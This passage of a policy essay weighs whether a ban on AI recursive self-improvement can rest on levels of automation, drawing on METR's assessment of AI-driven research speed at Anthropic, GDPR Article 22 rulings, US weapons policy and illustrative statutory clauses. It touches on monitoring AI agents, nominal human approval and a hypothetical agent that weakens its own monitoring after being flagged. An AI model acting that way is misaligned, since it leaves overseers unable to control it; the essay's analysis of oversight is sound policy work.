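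An AI-led line isn't necessarily closed, because AL4 includes a person who approves the outputs. Five tasks at AL4 could involve five people who each read the work carefully and sometimes reject it, or one person who approves all five without reading them carefully. Pistillo and colleagues treat a line of this kind as "effectively" automated. That is a cautious assumption for a reporting rule, where a false alarm leads only to an inquiry, but a criminal ban could not assume so much about the people involved.

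Epoch AI's list also leaves out decisions that a safety regulator would most want to know about. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing to a project, but not decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could therefore score every task on the list without reporting who decided to relax monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues propose a separate list of decisions that companies reserve for people.

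### METR's assessment and the fit between levels and speed

Part of the worry about recursive self-improvement is speed. If models improve faster than people can understand them, it may not matter much that a person approved each step. A level of automation is a good proxy for this danger only if research speeds up when the level rises and not otherwise.

METR's work at Anthropic offers a partial test. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing benchmark results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), staffing data and employee surveys, and that it also interviewed about 15 employees.

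The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. That answers part of the sceptics' objection about Anthropic's spending on computing, though a laboratory also uses compute for experiments and for running agents.

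METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would explain about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. But human researchers still controlled the process, and much of the gain came from their using models as research assistants.

A ban at AL5 would therefore not have prevented the doubling, because by Anthropic's count none of its work was at AL5. The evidence on a ban at AL4 is less clear. The faster pace dates from October 2025, and AI led less than 1% of the work as late as February 2026, which suggests that laboratories can speed up a good deal while people lead nearly everything. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI's own contribution may have grown mostly while AL4 was spreading, in which case a ban at AL4 might have slowed the research.

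The speed estimate is imprecise. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other laboratories' models. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to match to a level of automation. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

If speed is the danger, a legislature could try to regulate it directly, much as Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Pistillo and colleagues report that in November the company expected it might soon meet that definition. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. So experts can also disagree about whether a speed limit has been reached, even when the company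 wrote the limit itself.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reports a similar difference over an earlier warning sign. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily settle these disagreements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*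 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought they were still the right call because details of what drives the speedup could serve as a roadmap for others.

His argument has some force, and it points to a general enforcement problem. Laboratories least want their rivals to see the facts that would show how much AI contributes to their research. A court can hear evidence in private, but other laboratories would then have trouble learning from the case where the legal limit was.

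Asking employees is no substitute for such records. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The company's models were improving at about twice the old rate. Both numbers could be true if people were much faster at work that wasn't holding the research back, or they could be poor guesses. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, the framing and granularity of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An inspector who asked the same people how closely they supervise their agents should not expect stronger evidence.

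### The California and RAND proposals

California may be the first American state to turn some of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 that led to recommendations by a panel of four experts, which the state's Government Operations Agency set out in a report dated 16 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists among them a power "to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement", and describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the proposal as allowing "government limits on the use of AI to design AI". The article also lists a duty on developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

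These two descriptions of the power could lead to very different statutes. "Without human input" clearly covers self-succession. It probably doesn't cover the one-sentence goal, since one sentence is input, or the veto window if somebody had told the agents what to work on. "The use of AI to design AI" covers all three, and arguably the code suggestions as well. The word "can" in the first description is ambiguous in the same way as "should be able to" in the Beijing statement, since it could cover a model whose owners never let it build a successor.

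Neither account gives an automation level at which a cap would begin. The proposal is for a power to set limits, so a later bill or an agency would supply the definition. An agency could revise its definition as research changed and answer laboratories' questions about it. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

Pistillo and colleagues say that the agency recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, similar to what Anthropic has published voluntarily. A law that required only aggregate shares would capture the 26% figure but miss the closed loops. The law would also need to specify the tasks and who rates them. Otherwise, each company's figure could be compared only with its own figures from earlier years.

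The duty to disclose computing avoids the argument about adjectives, since a company can count the hours its chips spend on a job, but the company still has to decide which jobs count. An agent may use little computing for its own reasoning and a lot to run the experiments it designs. If only the first amount is "used to automate AI development", a company could report less computing for a week of unsupervised experiments than for a building full of researchers asking for code suggestions. If both count, the total would depend on the size of the models being tested as well as the agent's independence.

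The October 2026 RAND Corporation paper by Sarma and colleagues uses levels for a different purpose. Pistillo and colleagues describe its "autonomy level" as one factor in how much oversight a research agent needs. Under that approach, a higher level would bring more checking but would not by itself make the research illegal, so the ratings could be rough. If two inspectors rated an agent one level apart, the laboratory might get somewhat too much or too little supervision, which it could correct the following month. Under a ban at the same point on the scale, the same disagreement would determine whether somebody had committed an offence.

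## Existing laws that turn on how much a human takes part

European data-protection law and American weapons policy both set limits that depend on human involvement, and neither uses numbered levels. The European limit is older and has produced more disputes. A 1995 directive covered decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how organisations use personal data since May 2018, kept the phrase.

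### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

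Most AI research involves no decision about an individual, so Article 22 would rarely apply to it, but a drafter could borrow its word "solely". Read literally, a decision is not solely automated if a person takes any part in it, so a company could comply by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) say a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also tell companies to record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it happens, which is the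 closest they come to defining a level of automation.

An inspector could check a reviewer's authority in a company's written procedures, but competence is harder to establish. Advice on Article 22 on the Dutch Senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2024) sets a demanding test for government officials, who must understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. An official could meet this test for a rule that flags tax returns. If a legislature applied it strictly to AI research, perhaps nobody would qualify as a reviewer, because not even the developers of a large language model can fully explain why it recommends one experiment over another.

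The contract exception would also be dangerous to copy. In the regulators' example, a business that receives tens of thousands of job applications may sift them by fully automated means, because people could not practically do it. A laboratory whose agents produce thousands of changes a day could make the same argument, and that argument would get stronger as the agents did more of the work.

### A prohibition or a right to object

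Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions or only lets people object to them. The word "right" suggests that it only lets people object. Britain had read the 1995 directive that way, according to Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 contained no general prohibition and let people object by written notice. The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains, because the article lists cases in which automated decisions are allowed, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. Critics replied in IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning* that the regulators had turned a simple right to opt out into a "full blown prohibition".

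Whether a rule is a prohibition or a right to object would be decisive for AI research. A rejected borrower knows she was rejected and has a reason to complain. No particular person is in that position when an agent changes a training pipeline, so nobody would use a right to object. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question for the GDPR in December 2023, when it described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle" that individuals do not need to invoke.

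### The credit score that counted as a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

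If SCHUFA was right, there was a gap in OQ's legal protection. The lender that made the decision generally would not know how the score was calculated, and the agency that did know had not made a decision.

The Court divided Article 22 into three conditions. First, there had to be a decision, a term the regulation doesn't define and the Court thought broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision had to be based solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, it had to affect the person significantly. On this point the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. A score that plays a "determining role" in granting credit is therefore itself an automated decision.

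The Court's ruling would have been the same if a bank employee had signed every refusal. The Court did not examine how carefully such employees worked, because it found that the decision had been made earlier, when the score was produced without human involvement. It feared that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by treating the score as only preparation for someone else's decision.

The CJEU explains in its press release that it interprets EU law and the national court decides the dispute. After the judgment, the German court still had to determine whether a national statute authorised the scoring in OQ's case. Courts in other countries must follow the interpretation, but each would have to determine as a question of fact whether its own country's banks follow scores "in almost all cases".

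### An agent that recommends experiments

Under the Court's reasoning, an agent's recommendation counts as the decision if the people who approve it nearly always follow it. This partly solves the problem of which decision to grade on the Sheridan–Verplank scale. An inspector would start with the human approval and, if it depended almost entirely on the agent's output, grade that output instead.

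Suppose a manager approves 97 of the 100 experiments that an agent proposes. She may be approving without reading, or the agent may be good at proposing experiments. The SCHUFA test does not distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on the effect of the score and not on the quality of the review. The effect is what matters to a rejected borrower, but the quality of the review matters more in AI research, since a careful manager would stop a dangerous experiment even if she approved nearly everything else.

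The Court also gave no percentage. In Anthropic's farming experiment, analysts sided with their agent in 86% of their choices of method, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is "almost all".

Approval rates would also miss proposals that no human sees. The German court's finding concerned refusals, and an agent that considers 200 experiments and shows the manager ten has refused 190 by itself, however carefully she studies the ten. An inspector who wanted to apply SCHUFA faithfully would need to see the ideas the agent discarded as well as those it recommended.

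The Court's main argument, about the determining role of the score, does not depend on there being three parties. A laboratory could fairly point out that part of the Court's concern did, because the agency and the bank each held only half of what the borrower needed. That gap does not arise in a laboratory, which runs the agent, employs the manager and keeps the records of both.

### Uber's fraud reviewers

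Eight months before SCHUFA, a Dutch court had to judge the quality of human review directly, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the appeal, describes software that looked for fraud using dozens of rules and then passed cases to two members of a risk team. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the first ruling, Uber deactivated a driver only if both employees agreed.

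On the Sheridan–Verplank scale this arrangement is at level 5, because the account stays open until people approve its closure. The lower court accepted in March 2021 that people were meaningfully involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs. It found that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023).

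The appeal court reached this conclusion because Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and nothing indicated that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a flagged driver and then decided whether to close the account. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made human intervention plausible.

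The interview mattered because it could give the reviewers information that the software lacked. A comparable check in AI research would be for a reviewer to rerun an experiment or read the raw results before approving a change. This would be more convincing than a signature, but a laboratory could still reduce it to a routine, just as a company could hold a five-minute interview with every driver it had already decided to remove.

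Uber lost partly because it could not show what its reviewers did. In a criminal case, the prosecution would normally have to prove that the human review was only nominal, so poor records would make a laboratory harder to convict. A ban with criminal penalties would therefore need a separate duty to record how people reviewed the work.

WageIndicator's April 2023 entry on Ola summarises a case about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of journeys. Across the rulings, the court treated scoring drivers for fraud and assigning rides as automated decisions, so it reached a similar conclusion about scores before SCHUFA was decided.

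Uber also argued that explaining its anti-fraud systems would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that this could not justify refusing all information. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not complied, which cost it €584,000 in penalty payments. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to the court or regulator, which decides how much the individual may see. A similar procedure could let a judge examine evidence of the kind Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

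### Years of uncertainty

The SCHUFA case gave the CJEU its first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, the regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, and a German court referred the case to the CJEU in October 2021. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after the GDPR began to apply and 28 years after the directive that first used the phrase. If a dispute about an AI laboratory took as long, several generations of models would be released and replaced before the laboratory learned whether its arrangement was legal.

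The 2018 guidelines gave companies such as Uber notice that token review would not count, but they did not make clear how much review was enough. The first court to consider Uber's risk team found it sufficient. A laboratory that relied on such a ruling would have had good reason to feel safe for two years.

Whether a human took part at all can remain in dispute. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over its treatment of European drivers. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint in 2020. The decision covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

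Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. The company says 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, and the facts were still contested four years after it ended. Another claim, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides.

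These cases are more encouraging about courts' ability to prevent evasion. Uber's use of two reviewers and SCHUFA's separation of the score from the loan decision both looked compliant on paper, but the courts examined what had determined the result. This approach gives companies less notice of what the law requires, because their compliance then depends on how their reviewers behave.

A laboratory could reduce the uncertainty by logging how often reviewers overrule its agents, why, and what they examined before deciding. But if judges came to treat a low rejection rate as proof that review was not meaningful, a laboratory could tell its managers to reject one proposal in twenty at random. Its rejection rate would then look acceptable, though nearly all dangerous proposals would still be approved.

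### Britain's "meaningful" involvement and the EU proposal

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the British data-protection regulator (the ICO), explains the old wording as requiring "no human involvement in the decision-making process". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the definition so that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, adopting the word "meaningful" from regulators' guidance. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

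A manager who looks at each of 200 changes for only a few seconds would count as involved on a literal reading of the old wording, but she may not under the new wording. The Act therefore makes evasion harder, but it doesn't specify how much time or understanding would make her involvement meaningful. Ministers can make regulations describing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A government could use such a power to turn a vague standard into detailed rules, one kind of case at a time, and a company could read the rules before acting.

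Parliament also made the definition matter less. For most personal data, British organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards, including letting people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation that misjudges whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved will therefore usually have failed to provide a safeguard. Under a ban on AI research, the same mistake would make the work itself illegal.

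Eduverse's legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making* lists Article 22 as still in force in the EU but replaced in Britain by Articles 22A to 22D. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The amendment would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the arguments over SCHUFA's score and Uber's reviewers would still matter if it became law.

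### Weapons that select and engage targets

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon by its function, without grading the weapon or the operator. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile can therefore be semi-autonomous even though it steers itself, because a person chose its target.

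The directive restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle alone. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

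US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no scale for these levels. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and argued that no single amount of human judgement suits every context. A commander might exercise enough judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a defensive system, without approving each shot.

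Such flexibility can work inside a department that can question its own engineers, delay a project and change the rule. A developer can seek a decision before building anything, so it gets better notice than Uber or SCHUFA had. A company facing prosecution under the phrase "appropriate human judgement" usually could not get a decision in advance. The directive is an internal policy and has not produced a series of public judgments like the European cases, so outsiders know much less about how officials apply it to borderline weapons.

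The definition of an autonomous weapon is more precise than the requirement of appropriate judgement, and it closes one loophole in the older scales. It expressly includes weapons that can select and engage targets without further input even if their operators can override them, so an off switch or a veto would not take a weapon out of the category.

### The five cases under the two tests

To apply these tests to research, we have to treat running an experiment or changing a model as a significant decision under Article 22, and replace "targets" in the directive with experiments or model changes.

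| Case | Article 22, as the CJEU applied it to SCHUFA | Directive 3000.09, adapted to research |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Automated only if the researcher accepts nearly every suggestion | Not autonomous, because she selects every line |
| Settings search | Automated if researchers nearly always use the winning combination | Probably semi-autonomous, because a person set the limits |
| One-sentence goal | Automated for the experiments, and for the next goal if it nearly always follows the summary | Unclear |
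| Veto window | Automated if the manager rarely objects | Autonomous, because a power to override makes no difference |
| Self-succession | Automated | Autonomous |

The SCHUFA test fits AI research automation poorly. People have little reason to overrule a settings search, so its results nearly always determine what they do. The test would therefore put this routine technique in the same class as self-succession, but it could fail to cover a research agent whose ideas were often bad, because people frequently rejected them.

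The adapted directive separates the settings search from the veto window and self-succession, which most of the scales could not do. It can do this because whether a group of targets is "specific" is a rough measure of how much choice the machine has. A person who lists a thousand combinations of settings has specified the group, while someone who tells an agent to make the model better at arithmetic has arguably named a purpose and left the agent to find its own targets.

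The directive gives no test for how specific a group must be. An operator might select three particular tanks, every tank in a valley, or anything hostile within a hundred miles. As the group gets broader, at some point the weapon is choosing the targets. A laboratory could exploit the same uncertainty by replacing its one-sentence goal with a page listing every topic the agent might have chosen anyway.

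## Three ways to write a ban around a level of automation

A legislature could make a level of automation part of the offence, or it could forbid particular acts and use levels only to decide which laboratories must file reports. The three clauses below illustrate these choices. No legislature has proposed them, and a real statute would also need penalties, exemptions and longer definitions.

> **Clause A (illustration).** No person may carry out an AI research project at or above level 6 of the scale in Schedule 1. A project's level is the level at which software decides what to try or change next.

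> **Clause B (illustration).** No person may carry out a line of research in which AI performs every task in Schedule 2 at AL4 or above.

> **Clause C (illustration).** (1) Only a natural person may approve (a) a training run above the size in Schedule 3, (b) the use of a new model inside or outside the company, (c) the use of a model as the basis for developing another, or (d) any weakening of the monitoring of AI agents. (2) A developer must report to the regulator every task in Schedule 2 that AI performs at AL4 or above.

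Schedule 1 would reprint the ten Sheridan–Verplank levels in their 2000 wording. Schedule 2 would list five tasks: choosing a question; designing the experiment; writing the code; running the experiment and interpreting the results; and deciding what to do with the answer. The second sentence of Clause A specifies which decision an inspector grades. Clauses B and C use Epoch AI's scale, on which AI leads a task at AL4 and above.

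| Case | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Legal (level 5) | Legal | Legal, no report |
| Settings search | Illegal (level 7 or 8) | Legal | Legal, no report unless the program counts as AI |
| One-sentence goal | Illegal (level 7 to 9) | Legal, because the researcher chooses the goal | Legal with a report, if the agent makes no reserved decision |
| Veto window | Illegal (level 6) | Unclear: depends on who chooses what the agents work on | Legal with a report, unless a change weakens monitoring |
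| Self-succession | Illegal (level 7 to 10) | Illegal | Illegal |

The clauses agree on the code suggestions and on self-succession. In between, each of them produces at least one result that looks wrong.

Clause A bans the settings search because the program picks each trial without waiting for anyone. Exempting software that stays within limits set by a person would allow the search, but a laboratory could also use that exemption for the system given a one-sentence goal by writing down very wide limits. An exemption for programs that only vary a fixed list of numerical settings and can't write code would be harder to exploit. It would probably work, though somebody would have to update it as search methods changed.

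Clause B allows the one-sentence goal because the researcher chooses each goal herself, and choosing goals is one of the five tasks. She may base her choice entirely on a summary the agent wrote. If the summary ended with a suggested goal and she usually adopted it, an inspector could decide that AI now led that task as well, and the laboratory would be breaking the law even though its experiments were the same as before. Whether Clause B allows the veto window depends on the same task, because the agents already lead the rest of the work and the facts don't include who decides what they work on.

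Clause C allows the veto window, although 200 unread changes a day could alter the next model a great deal. A person has to approve any large training run, which limits the risk somewhat, since the changes may do little harm until somebody trains a model with them. But the approver relies on tests, and the agents may also have changed the code for those tests. If one of the 200 changes weakened the monitoring of agents, the manager's silence wouldn't count as approval and the laboratory would have broken the law.

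### A nominal approver under Clause A

Under Clause A, the laboratory with the veto window could comply by changing one setting, so that each batch waits until the manager clicks "approve all". This would move the arrangement from level 6 to level 5 and make it legal, but the manager could still approve batches without opening them.

The legislature could respond by requiring a separate approval for every change. At ten seconds each, 200 approvals would take 33 minutes a day, and the manager could give them all without reading anything. If the law also required at least five minutes per approval, the work would take nearly 17 hours a day, and the laboratory would need two or three approvers. The laboratory could avoid this by bundling the 200 changes into 20 larger ones, which would take 100 minutes to approve. To prevent that, the law would have to define a single change.

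Drafters could instead require approval to be "meaningful", as Britain's data-protection law now does for human involvement, and leave the courts to decide what qualifies. That would address approval by merely pressing a button, but it would lose Clause A's main advantage, which was clear notice of what the law requires.

Self-succession can escape the ban in the same way. If the system submits its whole plan for the next generation as a single item and an engineer clicks to approve it, the project is at level 5 on a literal reading.

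### Splitting a line, or keeping one task human

Adding an approval button would help a laboratory less under Clause B, because AL4 already includes a person who approves the outputs. The laboratory would do better to dispute the meaning of "line of research" and "every".

Suppose AI leads all five tasks in a line of research, and the laboratory divides the work into three projects. In the first, agents choose a question and design an experiment, and the project ends with a written proposal. In the second, agents turn the proposal into code, run the experiment and write up the results. In the third, an agent decides what to do with the results. No project contains every task on the list, so none is illegal.

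The natural fix is to treat projects as one line whenever one uses the results of another. In a laboratory nearly every project does, since the teams share training code, data and models. Applied broadly, this rule would merge all the company's work into a single line, which would be legal as long as one person chose one question anywhere in it. A company could therefore avoid the ban by splitting its projects under a narrow definition or merging them under a broad one. An inspector could follow the results from one project to the next and look for a human decision between them, but the laboratory is well placed to obscure whether there was one.

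American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino money had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under the limit. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved that he knew the splitting was illegal, and Congress then removed that requirement. This kind of rule works for cash because anyone can add up the amounts. There is no agreed way to total research, and laboratories divide work among teams for ordinary reasons, so a prosecutor would have to show why a particular laboratory divided its work as it did.

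Even more simply, a laboratory could get around Clause B by keeping a person on one of the five listed tasks and making her part as small as possible. Inventing an extra task for her, such as a monthly memo, would not help because only listed tasks count.

Chan and colleagues warn that AI research could be almost entirely automated and still wait on one human step, so that automating that step would speed research up dramatically while barely changing the statistics. Suppose each of the five tasks takes a person 20 hours and an agent one hour. If agents do four of them, a round of research takes 24 hours, 20 of them the person's. If agents do all five, it takes five hours. A ban on automating the last task would prevent that jump in speed, which is the best argument for Clause B.

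But the person can also spend less time. If she takes five minutes to pick the top item from the agents' ranked list of questions, a round takes four hours and five minutes, slightly less than with no person. An inspector could argue that AI led the choice of question and she merely approved it. The case would then depend on whether picking from a ranked list counts as making the decision, which is AL3, or as approving an output, which is AL4.

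### Reserved decisions and real approval

Clause C is based on a list that Pistillo and colleagues put forward for reporting purposes, with no ban in mind. They want companies to disclose which consequential "go/no-go" decisions they will keep in human hands, because outsiders can't tell at present. Anthropic has said it is considering a requirement for human approval of certain decisions, but not which ones. Their candidates are:

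- approving a costly training run
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of agents
- using a particular saved version of a model as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing work on the basis of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

Most of these would suit a statute better than a level of automation does, because they are events with dates. A laboratory knows in advance when it needs a person, and an inspector can look for that person's name. The exception is scaling up experiments, which laboratories do constantly. Reserving it for a person would recreate the manager's queue of 200 changes, so Clause C covers only training runs above a stated size.

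Even a rare approval can become a formality. Suppose agents have prepared everything a manager sees when she approves a large training run, including a memo that recommends going ahead. She reads the memo, finds no mistakes and signs. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying people involved in such decisions on whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the documents or made a recommendation that they adopted without much change. All four could be true here, and the laboratory would still have complied with Clause C.

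The planted-flaw test that Pistillo and colleagues propose would help show whether approvers use their own judgment. American law already imposes a similar test on clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the tester knows, alongside samples from patients, or face sanctions.

This test is hard to use as proof of an offence because few decisions are reserved. If a company approves 12 large training runs a year and plants three flawed requests, a manager who spots only half of all flaws has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three and scoring 100%. Measuring her rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 100 planted requests. The test is much better as a warning, since a company whose managers overrode none of ten planted requests would have a problem whatever the margin of error.

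Clause C also needs a rule for an agent that makes a reserved decision against instructions. Pistillo and colleagues would have companies describe every such instance. They cite an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that used those hours to weaken its own monitoring would have broken Clause C without any person choosing to.

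A criminal version would probably have to cover only people who knowingly let agents make reserved decisions or recklessly leave them able to do so. Khanna's proposed penalties have roughly this form. They would apply to developers who "disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems" or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. A prosecutor could prove any of these acts without grading the level of automation.

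### The case for levels

The case for levels is stronger than these failures suggest, because legislatures often use imperfect categories. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1106, a bill on AI agents, quotes the bill's author as arguing that lawmakers who can't distinguish tools by their authority, capabilities and risks could regulate them too much or too little. Drunk-driving laws accept a poor fit in exchange for a numerical limit. In most American states, a driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% is guilty even if she drives perfectly, and some drivers below the limit are more dangerous than she is.

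The comparison with drink-driving limits can justify using a level of automation that matches the danger only loosely, but not one on which inspectors disagree, because two laboratories that test the same blood will report nearly the same alcohol level. It also doesn't address evasion. A developer might lower a system's level by adding a person to the process, and a driver has no similar way to lower her blood alcohol.

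A regulator could supply some of the missing precision through rulings and safe harbours (descriptions of conduct that the law will treat as legal). American export controls work partly this way. Exporters usually classify their own products against a government list, and they can ask the Commerce Department to classify one if they're unsure. Wilful violations can bring 20 years in prison, so severe penalties can depend on technical categories that companies apply themselves.

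Rulings would help most with notice, because a laboratory could ask before it acted. They would also improve agreement by letting one body make the final decision. They would help less with evasion, because if the regulator announced that ten minutes of review per change was enough, laboratories would review each change for exactly ten minutes. Rulings also suit things that stay the same, such as a machine tool, which is the same product a year after its classification. An engineer can take an afternoon to change what an agent may do without approval, and the ruling would then no longer apply.

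Setting the threshold below the point of danger would create a margin for error. If the danger began at AL5 and the ban at AL4, an inspector who graded a dangerous project one level too low would still find it illegal. The margin would also make evasion harder, because a developer of a self-succession system would have to show that people gave the AI "close" direction, and giving them a button to press would not be enough. But the threshold would fall in a crowded part of the scale, just above most of the work that Anthropic measured, so most disputes would concern ordinary research that posed no special danger.

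Supporters of levels can also point out that nearly every scale puts the code suggestions near the bottom and self-succession at or near the top. A ban confined to the top would do well on agreement and fit, and a developer would hardly be surprised that it covered a system people could only switch off. No laboratory has disclosed such a system, so the ban would place little burden on the industry now, and it would already be in place if one appeared.

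That is a reasonable argument for a backstop, but a weaker one for levels in general, because the system could still leave the top of the scale if a nominal approver were added, and laboratories today work in the middle. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the early stages of a feedback loop in researchers' use of AI and others who see something more mundane. Both groups are looking at the same practice, and a scale with clear extremes won't settle their disagreement.

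### Who classifies, and who has to prove it

The company can classify its own projects at the lowest cost, because it knows the facts and can grade a project before starting it. But it also gains the most from a low grade, as the dispute over Tesla's Level 2 classification showed. Chan and colleagues say companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent third parties corroborate the companies' results or collect the data themselves.

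Some bills would provide such outsiders. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a proposal by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. Khanna's bill, as Common Dreams reports, would put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory who would report directly to the new federal agency. The reporting line matters because an auditor who depends on the company for access can check only what the company shows. Pistillo and colleagues note that a planned check on how much computing Anthropic devoted to safety dropped out of the scope of METR's assessment there midway through.

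A regulator can demand documents and make rulings that bind both sides, but it would struggle to act quickly, because it would need staff who understood the research and could decide before the arrangement changed. A sensible division of labour would be for the company to grade every project, an auditor to regrade a random sample without seeing the company's answers, and the regulator to settle the differences. The regrading would also measure how often independent raters agreed.

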